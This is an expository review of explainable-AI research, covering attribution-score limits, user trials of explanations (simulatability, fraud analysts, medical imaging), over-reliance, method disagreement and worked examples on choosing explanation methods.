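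The theorem limits the conclusions a user can draw from attribution scores, but later papers restate it loosely. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP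 and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The researchers mention a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A score near zero is not enough to support that conclusion, although the theorem does not show that it was false.

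The gradient is a reliable guide for small enough changes, but these may have to be tiny. At (0.33, 0.33), the alarm can rise by only another 0.01.

### Asking the network directly

Someone who wants to know how the output responds to a feature can change the feature and run the network. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed this approach for the question of whether a network is sensitive to a feature at all. The program tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its present value, and reports an effect if the output changes. It never reports an effect where there is none. If there is an effect of size ε somewhere in that range, and the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the probability of detecting it is at least

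1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

For an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, with L = 1, the probability after n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or about 92% for five runs. Direct queries succeed where the scores fail because the queries measure the output in the range the user asked about, while a complete score also depends on the output at the baseline, which may be far from that range.

Testing takes many more runs when features can act together. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check, with a probability above 90%, whether a network responds to any combination of changes in ten pixels, such as the pixels of a watermark. At 100 images per second, that takes a little over three minutes. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can check all the pixels of a photograph this way. The user has to decide beforehand which region to test,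 how far to change it and how large an effect would matter. A heatmap can suggest the region, but its scores can't show whether the network responds to changes there.

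## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who reads it

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. An operator who sees the alarm's Integrated Gradients scores of (1/3, 2/3) could easily conclude that the level would fall to 1/3 without the second sign, when it would stay at 1. An operator who read "either sign alone is enough" would have reached the right answer.

An explanation may also tell readers only what they already know or, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, be correct but too coarse to be useful. It may also answer the wrong question. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue that users often can't tell which technique would answer their question. For example, a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual rather than feature scores. Their paper includes no experiment, but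 trials with users give some reason to take the argument seriously.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers often use a classification that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017:

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | Their real work | Fraud analysts review real orders |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Students predict a model's output |
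| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None | A program runs a deletion test |

The lower levels are cheaper, but their results may not carry over to the higher ones. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used explanations to predict a model's output. How well they did so did not predict whether the explanations would help them make real decisions.

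### Can people predict the model's output?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs. Researchers measure how much an explanation helps by comparing how accurately people predict those outputs with and without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

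Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations.
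2. They predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The explained examples were separate from the test inputs because some explanations reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the surrogate's prediction. The network was right on only half of the test inputs, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

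On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1 point, well within the margin of error. Explanations that compared the input with a prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, again with a margin of 9. The researchers found no clear benefit from anchors, from examples of small changes that flip the output, or from all the methods combined.

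One review called a film "bittersweet", and that word alone was the anchor for the network's positive verdict. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the anchor's rule no longer applied and didn't help participants predict that the verdict would change.

Each participant's first round served as the control in this trial. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also had more practice by the second round. A separate group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown the effect of practice. That effect was probably small, because the combined explanations raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the census data. Chance is a bigger concern, because the LIME result is one of ten comparisons between methods and types of data. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be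 about 40%.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether participants would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A developer who only asks users whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it helps them.

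Language models could replace human participants at much lower cost, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanations. A good score would then not show whether the explanation is useful.

### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model, a collection of decision trees, gave each order a risk score, and the analysts decided whether to accept the orders it was uncertain about. They worked first with the order's details alone. The second stage added the score, and the third added the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees.

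Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the orders instead of half, and analysts could refer a doubtful order to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

They replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

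loss = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

On a $100 order, missing a fraud counted as a $300 loss and wrongly blocking a purchase as an $80 loss. Accuracy would have been misleading because an analyst who approved every order would have been right about 85% of the time.

| What the analysts saw | First trial: accuracy | First trial: seconds per order | Second trial: revenue lost | Second trial: seconds per order |
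|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first trial, the analysts decided faster with explanations than with the order details alone, but no more accurately. The score alone had already produced this gain in speed. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

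In the second trial, explanations slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone and did not significantly reduce the losses. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones, although the analysts reported more confidence with the real ones. In interviews, they said the explanations had helped them decide where to look in the order data.

The study had only three analysts, so its results may not apply to others. All three saw the explanations after the other conditions, but this order can't easily account for the slowdown, because practice should have made them faster.

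### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured people's accuracy on a classification task, with different participants in each condition. People who saw the AI's predictions and explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no AI support, but only 0.09 higher than people who saw the predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, the advantage over predictions alone is less than one point.

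Even this small effect may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which is not statistically significant, and in those with the highest it was 0.28. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance.

The gap between 0.52 and 0.09 shows why the control group needs to see the AI's predictions. Otherwise, the measured effect of the explanation includes the effect of the predictions. This may be why medical reviews differ. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. One example is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the AI's diagnoses may account for much of that rise. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial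 intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

One of the more encouraging trials used an intrinsic method. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their network, trained on dermatologists' annotations, named the characteristics it detected and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 79.9% with the network's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, an effect size of 0.29. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. However, the dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so a second look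 alone might have produced some of the gain. For this reason, Haag excluded trials in which the same people worked under several conditions.

Explanations may help mainly when they contain information that people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies with this in mind. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could already see, and their decisions hardly improved.

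### Over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and people follow it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is 0.8·0.7 + 0.2·0.3 = 62%. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow it to 90%, their accuracy rises to 74%, but they catch 10% of the AI's errors instead of 30%. A trial therefore has to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

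In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps and prototypes help the people who see them. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

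| Method | Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (adds up evidence from small image regions) | Heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (a decision tree of prototypes) | Prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, and with Grad-CAM they believed wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones. The study had no group without explanations, because its members would have had nothing to judge by, so the figures don't show how much the explanations increased people's belief.

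In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right but only 26% when it was wrong, about what guessing would achieve. Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to how well the heatmaps located the object, so the automatic localisation measures would have been a poor substitute for the trial.

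*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE was unfair to prototype methods because it grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values. Many of these networks compare an image with all their prototypes and use those values to classify it. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations in HIVE because pilot studies suggested that the full versions would overwhelm people. HIVE's results may therefore underestimate what someone could learn from a full ProtoPNet explanation, but few users are likely to study one.

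Newer trials of explanations in words have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation affected how often people followed the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen a wrong prediction were right 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, without a measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. However, the confidence interval for the odds ratio begins at 1.00, which would mean no effect.

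One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Show me the evidence* also lists evaluative AI, which encourages users to weigh the evidence for themselves, and indications of how certain the model is. Explanations can reduce over-reliance too. The review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice.

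Technical training does not reliably prevent people from misunderstanding explanations. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted explanation tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts meant. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this work as a reason to be cautious about practitioners' enthusiasm, since people can like explanations they have misunderstood.

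### Designing a trial

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82 user studies. The reasons for rejecting the others make a useful checklist. Of the rejected papers, 84 had no user study and 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself. Another 19 used a simulated AI, which may not have the limitations of a real model and explanation method. In 18, the participants lacked relevant knowledge; for example, people without medical training judged breast cancer predictions. According to the review, most studies measure understanding, trust and performance. Trust is the hardest of these to interpret, because more trust is harmful when the AI is wrong.

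To test the chest X-ray network's heatmaps, a hospital could randomly divide its radiologists into three groups. The first would see only the network's diagnosis, the second would also see its heatmap, and the third would see the diagnosis with a heatmap from another patient's film. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the heatmap's content matters or merely its presence. Each group would need to see enough wrong diagnoses for the hospital to measure over-reliance.

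Such a trial may need more radiologists than any hospital has. A comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5, but nearly 2,000 for Haag's average effect of 0.09. Small trials can therefore rule out large benefits but will usually fail to detect small ones.

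### How often researchers run such tests

Only 11% of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people.

The two figures differ mainly because the researchers searched differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model check every paper for a user study. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and counted all the others as having no test. Their search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". The search would apparently have missed even the fraud trial by Jesus and colleagues, whose abstract describes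 the experiment in other words. The true share in their collection is therefore probably higher than 0.7%, although Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise it only to 7%.

The two figures also come from different collections, the 11% from three selective machine-learning conferences and the 0.7% from a decade of papers and preprints in many fields.

The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. In many, the researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Hase and Bansal's results suggest that these answers are weak evidence of whether the explanations would help anyone predict what the model will do.

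## Choosing a method for a given case, and how practitioners choose in fact

Because researchers rarely test explanations on people, someone choosing a method usually can't look up which one has helped in a similar case. The Field Guide instead offers two lookup tables, one for visualisation and distillation methods and one for intrinsic methods. Each row covers one paper and lists the type of data, problem and network it used. The user looks for rows that match their own case on all three.

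Suppose a hospital has a convolutional network that classifies chest X-rays. The user looks for image data, classification and "CNN", and also considers rows marked "no specific requirements" (any deep network) or "model agnostic" (any model). This rules out methods for translation or recurrent networks but leaves more than a dozen candidates, including Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME.

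Each row lists the types of model on which researchers tried a method, but the method may work on others too. For example, the entry for Zintgraf and colleagues' prediction difference analysis is "CNN", although the method only needs a model that outputs probabilities.

The tables don't help in choosing among the remaining candidates, because they leave out the user's question, the reader, the computation required and any test results. A gradient heatmap takes one backward pass, while each of Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took about 60,000 model runs. In their chapter on evaluation, Ras and colleagues mention doubts about the correctness of deconvolution and LRP, but the tables don't mark these methods as doubtful. Sarpong and Commey have compiled published results of the weight-randomisation test. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation failed it, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients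 passed, and the results for Grad-CAM depended on the variant. They list no results for LIME or KernelSHAP.

A later chapter of the Field Guide fills some of these gaps with three questions for designers:

1. Who is the user? An expert may want technical detail that helps to improve the network, while other users mainly want to know whether it is working sensibly.
2. How much depends on the network's decisions, and how quickly must someone act on them? A driver needs an explanation that is quick to compute and read. A doctor who may have to justify a treatment needs one that other people can inspect.
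3. Can the explanation be reused? Designing one for a single type of user with a single type of problem is expensive. Model-agnostic methods have an advantage here, because they also work on the next network.

These questions help describe a good explanation, but they aren't linked to particular rows of the tables. Ras and colleagues acknowledge that few methods were designed for urgent or high-stakes decisions.

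### Starting from the question or the reader

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started from what users ask. They wrote down questions that existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers at IBM to find out what else users wanted to know. The result was the XAI Question Bank, with nine categories of question. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matched the categories to methods. The examples in this table are for a model that predicts a patient's risk:

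| Category | Example | Possible source of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model work overall? | Surrogate tree, rules, overall feature importance |
| Why | Why is this patient's risk high? | LIME, SHAP, anchors, similar patients |
| Why not | Why isn't the risk low? | Contrastive features, typical low-risk patients |
| How to be that | What would make the prediction low? | Counterfactuals |
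| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the prediction? | Anchors |
| What if | What if the patient were ten years older? | Changing the input and running the model |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy and uncertainty figures |
| Data | Which patients did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What is the score for? | Documentation of the model |

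The last three categories need facts about the model, and no explanation method can supply them.

In a trial of this approach at a hospital, nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions about a network that predicted events such as unplanned hospital stays. One participant asked why a patient's risk was high, what the demographics of the training data were, and whether she could adjust the patient's care. Liao and colleagues classified the last question as "how to be that". Their guide would suggest a counterfactual for it, but that only identifies an input that would lower the model's score. The doctor needs medical evidence to find out whether a different treatment would help the patient.

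The original question bank relied on designers' accounts of what users want. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs directly.

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) first ask who needs the explanation, then what it should explain and how to present it. They divide readers into four groups: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, meaning the patients or customers whom the decisions affect. What to explain depends on scope, whether the reader cares about inputs or internal mechanisms, access to the model, and cost. The explanation can be presented as numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool. They suggest circuit tracing for developers, LIME and SHAP for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators, validators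 and subjects.

Dhar and colleagues depart from these suggestions in their own example. A model predicts that a patient with heart failure will soon be back in hospital, and a clinician must decide whether to intervene. The hospital can only use explanation methods that need little computing power. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP, shown as a ranked bar chart, although they had recommended counterfactuals for operators and noted that KernelSHAP often needs hundreds of model runs. They describe their suggestions as starting points, and the example is a thought experiment, so they have not tested whether the bar chart would help the clinician.

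### One alarm, several correct answers

The alarm model shows why the question has to come first. All these answers are correct for the input (1, 1), where the alarm level is 1:

| Method | Answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the level change if one sign changes very slightly? |
| Single removal | (0, 0) | How far does the level fall if only this sign disappears? |
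| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | How much of the rise from 0 comes from each sign if both strengthen together? |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does each sign add, on average, if the signs appear one at a time in random order? |
| Anchor | One of the signs | What is enough to keep the level at 1? |
| Smallest deletion | Both signs | What must disappear before the level changes? |
| Counterfactual | (0.5, 0) | What is the nearest input with a level of 0.5? |

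An operator who wants to know whether one faulty sensor could silence the alarm needs single removal. Someone dividing the cost of a false alarm between two suppliers might prefer Shapley values, although the model can't be used to decide whether that division is fair. None of the answers is wrong, but readers can easily misread a pair of scores if they aren't told which question it answers.

Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with any attribution. This is how it might look for Integrated Gradients on the alarm, computed with 50 steps:

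| Item | Report for the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The alarm level at (1, 1) |
| 2. Features and display | Two signs, with scores shown unscaled |
| 3. Baseline | (0, 0) |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | A strength of 0 |
| 5. Path or sampling | A straight line with 50 steps |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance |
| 7. Approximation error | Scores of (0.32, 0.64), which add up to 4% too little |
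| 8. Sanity check | Scores change to (0.42, 0.56) if the weights are 3 and 4 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.26; lowering a sign by 0.01 moves the scores by less than 0.01 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Scores don't predict the effect of removing one sign |

Infidelity, in the ninth item, compares the changes that the scores predict with the changes that occur:

infidelity = E_I[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

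Here φ stands for the scores and I for a change subtracted from the input. If the change removes one sign at a time, the scores predict drops of 0.32 and 0.64, but the level doesn't fall. The average squared error is (0.32² + 0.64²)/2, or about 0.26. An operator who saw that figure might hesitate to use the scores to predict what happens when a sensor fails.

The checklist makes an attribution reproducible, but it doesn't set a limit for acceptable infidelity or require researchers to say who will read the scores. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

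### An image classifier that may use a shortcut

Suppose the chest X-ray network does well at the hospital that trained it and badly at another. An engineer wants to know which parts of the film the network relies on, so she draws heatmaps for a few hundred films from both hospitals. Grad-CAM can find the region with little computation, and Integrated Gradients can add detail. Sarpong and Commey advise against a black baseline for images and prefer a blurred or average one. This is good advice for X-rays, because air-filled lungs look dark on the film and could nearly disappear from a heatmap made with a black baseline.

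Many of the heatmaps highlight a mark in the corner of the film. To test whether the network uses it, the engineer pastes the mark onto 200 films that the network classified as healthy. As a control, she pastes a patch of ordinary film of the same size in the same place. If the mark changes 60 predictions to "ill" and the control changes 4, the network responds to the mark.

She should report the network's version, how she chose the films, and both counts, using a heatmap only as an illustration. She should also state that she tested only one mark, because the network may use other shortcuts. After retraining the network without the mark, she can repeat the test and remeasure accuracy at the second hospital.

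An engineer who already suspects the mark can skip the heatmap and go straight to the pasting test. Heatmaps are also a poor choice if the shortcut affects the whole image, such as the contrast of one hospital's scanner. It would be better to adjust the contrast of the films and see whether the predictions change.

### A refused loan

A rejected loan applicant asks what would have got her the loan. This is a "how to be that" question, so she needs a counterfactual, which the Field Guide's tables don't include. Suppose the bank's network approves applications that score at least 0.5, and hers scored 0.42. The search for a counterfactual may change only things she can influence, not her age. It finds that an application for £8,000 instead of £10,000 would score 0.51.

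The bank can test this by running the network on the altered application, but it first has to update every column that depends on the loan size, such as the ratio of repayments to income. Otherwise it will be testing an application that nobody could submit. It should also try slightly different values, because a score of 0.51 leaves little room for a change in her circumstances.

The bank could then tell the applicant in one sentence that the model in use on 3 March would have approved a loan of £8,000 with all her other details unchanged. If the bank has since replaced that model, it should tell her, because the new one may decide differently. In its own records, the bank should note which columns the search could change and how the search measured distance. Plain wording also matters, as Dhar and colleagues warn that polished explanations of decisions such as loan refusals can undermine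 accountability.

If an applicant's record contains another person's bankruptcy, the bank should show her the record and correct it. Advising her to borrow less would be insulting. If she suspects discrimination, an auditor should compare refusals and errors across groups of similar applicants, because an explanation of one applicant's decision can't reveal a pattern. And if a readable model predicts as well as the network, the bank doesn't need the network.

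### A language model's wrong answer

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat. The shop's current policy allows 14 days, but the chatbot's answer is 30. The prompt contains both the current policy and an old newsletter that mentions 30 days. The developer wants to know whether the newsletter caused the mistake.

The developer should start by running the same prompt several times. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. It is also unclear whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents, and gradients take a lot of compute for the largest models. Here documents are the natural unit, since he can remove a document from the prompt.

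Suppose the chatbot answers "30" in 18 of 20 runs. It gives that answer in only 1 of 20 runs when the newsletter is removed, and in 17 of 20 when an unrelated text of the same length is removed instead. This is good evidence that the newsletter causes this answer. With an open model, he could also calculate a contrastive attribution for "30" against "14" to find the sentence involved, then delete that sentence to check.

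He should record the model's version, the sampling settings, the full prompt and all three counts. Once he has removed the newsletter, he should try other questions about the shop's policies, because the chatbot may have relied on it to answer some of them correctly.

Asking the chatbot why it said 30 days is easier, but Dhar and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unfaithful. The customer needs only the correct policy, not an explanation. Attribution over the prompt is the wrong tool if the model made an arithmetic mistake or the prompt never contained the fact. A calculator or a reliable source would be more useful.

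### When methods disagree

Practitioners often apply several methods to the same prediction and get conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

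The interviewees paid little attention to the sizes of the scores, because 24 of them thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared more about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the proportion of top features that two explanations share:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

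If two lists of five features have three in common, their agreement is 0.6.

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of the segments had a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

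On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is to be expected, because only the second pair multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things.

The researchers showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, to find out how they chose when the two conflicted. The explanations were for a network that predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were that one method was better in general, for example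 because its theory was stronger or its paper more recent. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Choosing a method by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults in a network. If the network depended on a defendant's race, for example, the faithful explanation might look wrong.

Fourteen of the participants in Krishna and colleagues' study had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing the method with the best documentation, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring something, such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

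Sarpong and Commey suggest a more systematic approach. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measures the approximation error. The user should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. The alarm model shows a gap in this procedure. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores even when they share the output, features and baseline and have no approximation error, because they follow different paths from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey say elsewhere in their paper that the path has to match as well, and users should add it to the list.

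Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. The plain gradient and single removal both give (0, 0) for the alarm, so a user who trusted their agreement might wrongly conclude that neither sign mattered.

A network can be trained so that explanation methods agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that rewards similar scores from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, this also increased the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ranked in the same order, from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the training may make the network more like a linear model, and acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make the network more interpretable. Their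 method can't help someone choose between two explanations of a network that is already in use.

### What practitioners use and why

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explainability method. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 70.6%, and those respondents named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice:

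| Reason or experience | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because of rigorous research | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check quality | 44.1% |
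| Had difficulty explaining results to end users | 44.1% |
| Found that the methods helped significantly | 44.1% |

Choosing a well-documented tool is sensible up to a point, because mistakes in a practitioner's own code can also ruin an explanation. The way practitioners check explanations is more worrying, because the most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible.

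Another 32.4% said the methods had helped moderately, so about three quarters reported at least a moderate benefit. Controlled trials found only small effects, but they mostly measured whether explanations improved other people's decisions, while more than half of these respondents wanted to debug a model or understand patterns in data. Explanations may well be more useful for those purposes, since a developer can follow up a misleading heatmap with further tests.

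The survey can't settle this. With 34 respondents, the margin of error on 44.1% would be about 17 percentage points even if they were a random sample. They probably weren't, because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out.

### Letting a language model choose

Vlases and Morrison think the choice of method shouldn't be left to users at all. Their argument is that different techniques answer different questions, and that users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, while most systems require somebody to pick a technique. Most users can't be expected to know which technique suits their question. The one they choose, ê, may therefore fall outside the set that would help:

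ê ∉ E*(ω)

Here ω describes the input, the output and what the user doesn't understand about them, and E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would resolve the user's uncertainty. Vlases and Morrison call this the selection problem. It also arises when a developer chooses one technique in advance for all users.

They propose letting a language model choose the method. The user types a question, and the model identifies its type, perhaps using the XAI Question Bank, and runs a suitable technique. They sketch a version for medical images with four techniques, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to direct the questions. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Explainability in Context* that no single method suits every case, but they bring in language models later, to put a finished explanation into plain words.

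The weakest premise is that users choose badly. It is plausible, and Vlases and Morrison cite evidence that people find some of the question bank's categories hard to tell apart. But poor results in user trials don't show that a bad choice of technique caused them. In the second fraud trial, explanations with random features did about as well as real ones, so a better choice among LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter would probably have made little difference.

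The proposed system could also fail in new ways. The language model might misinterpret the question, or choose the right technique but present an unfaithful result fluently. It would also need to detect when no technique is suitable. Under its definition, E*(ω) can be empty, as it is for the applicant with someone else's bankruptcy on her record, but Vlases and Morrison describe no step for that case.

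They have not yet tested the system with users, and suggest comparing it with an interface where people choose the techniques themselves. An easier first test would be to give the language model questions like the 54 from the hospital and compare its choices with experts' choices, including on questions where the experts would choose no explanation method.
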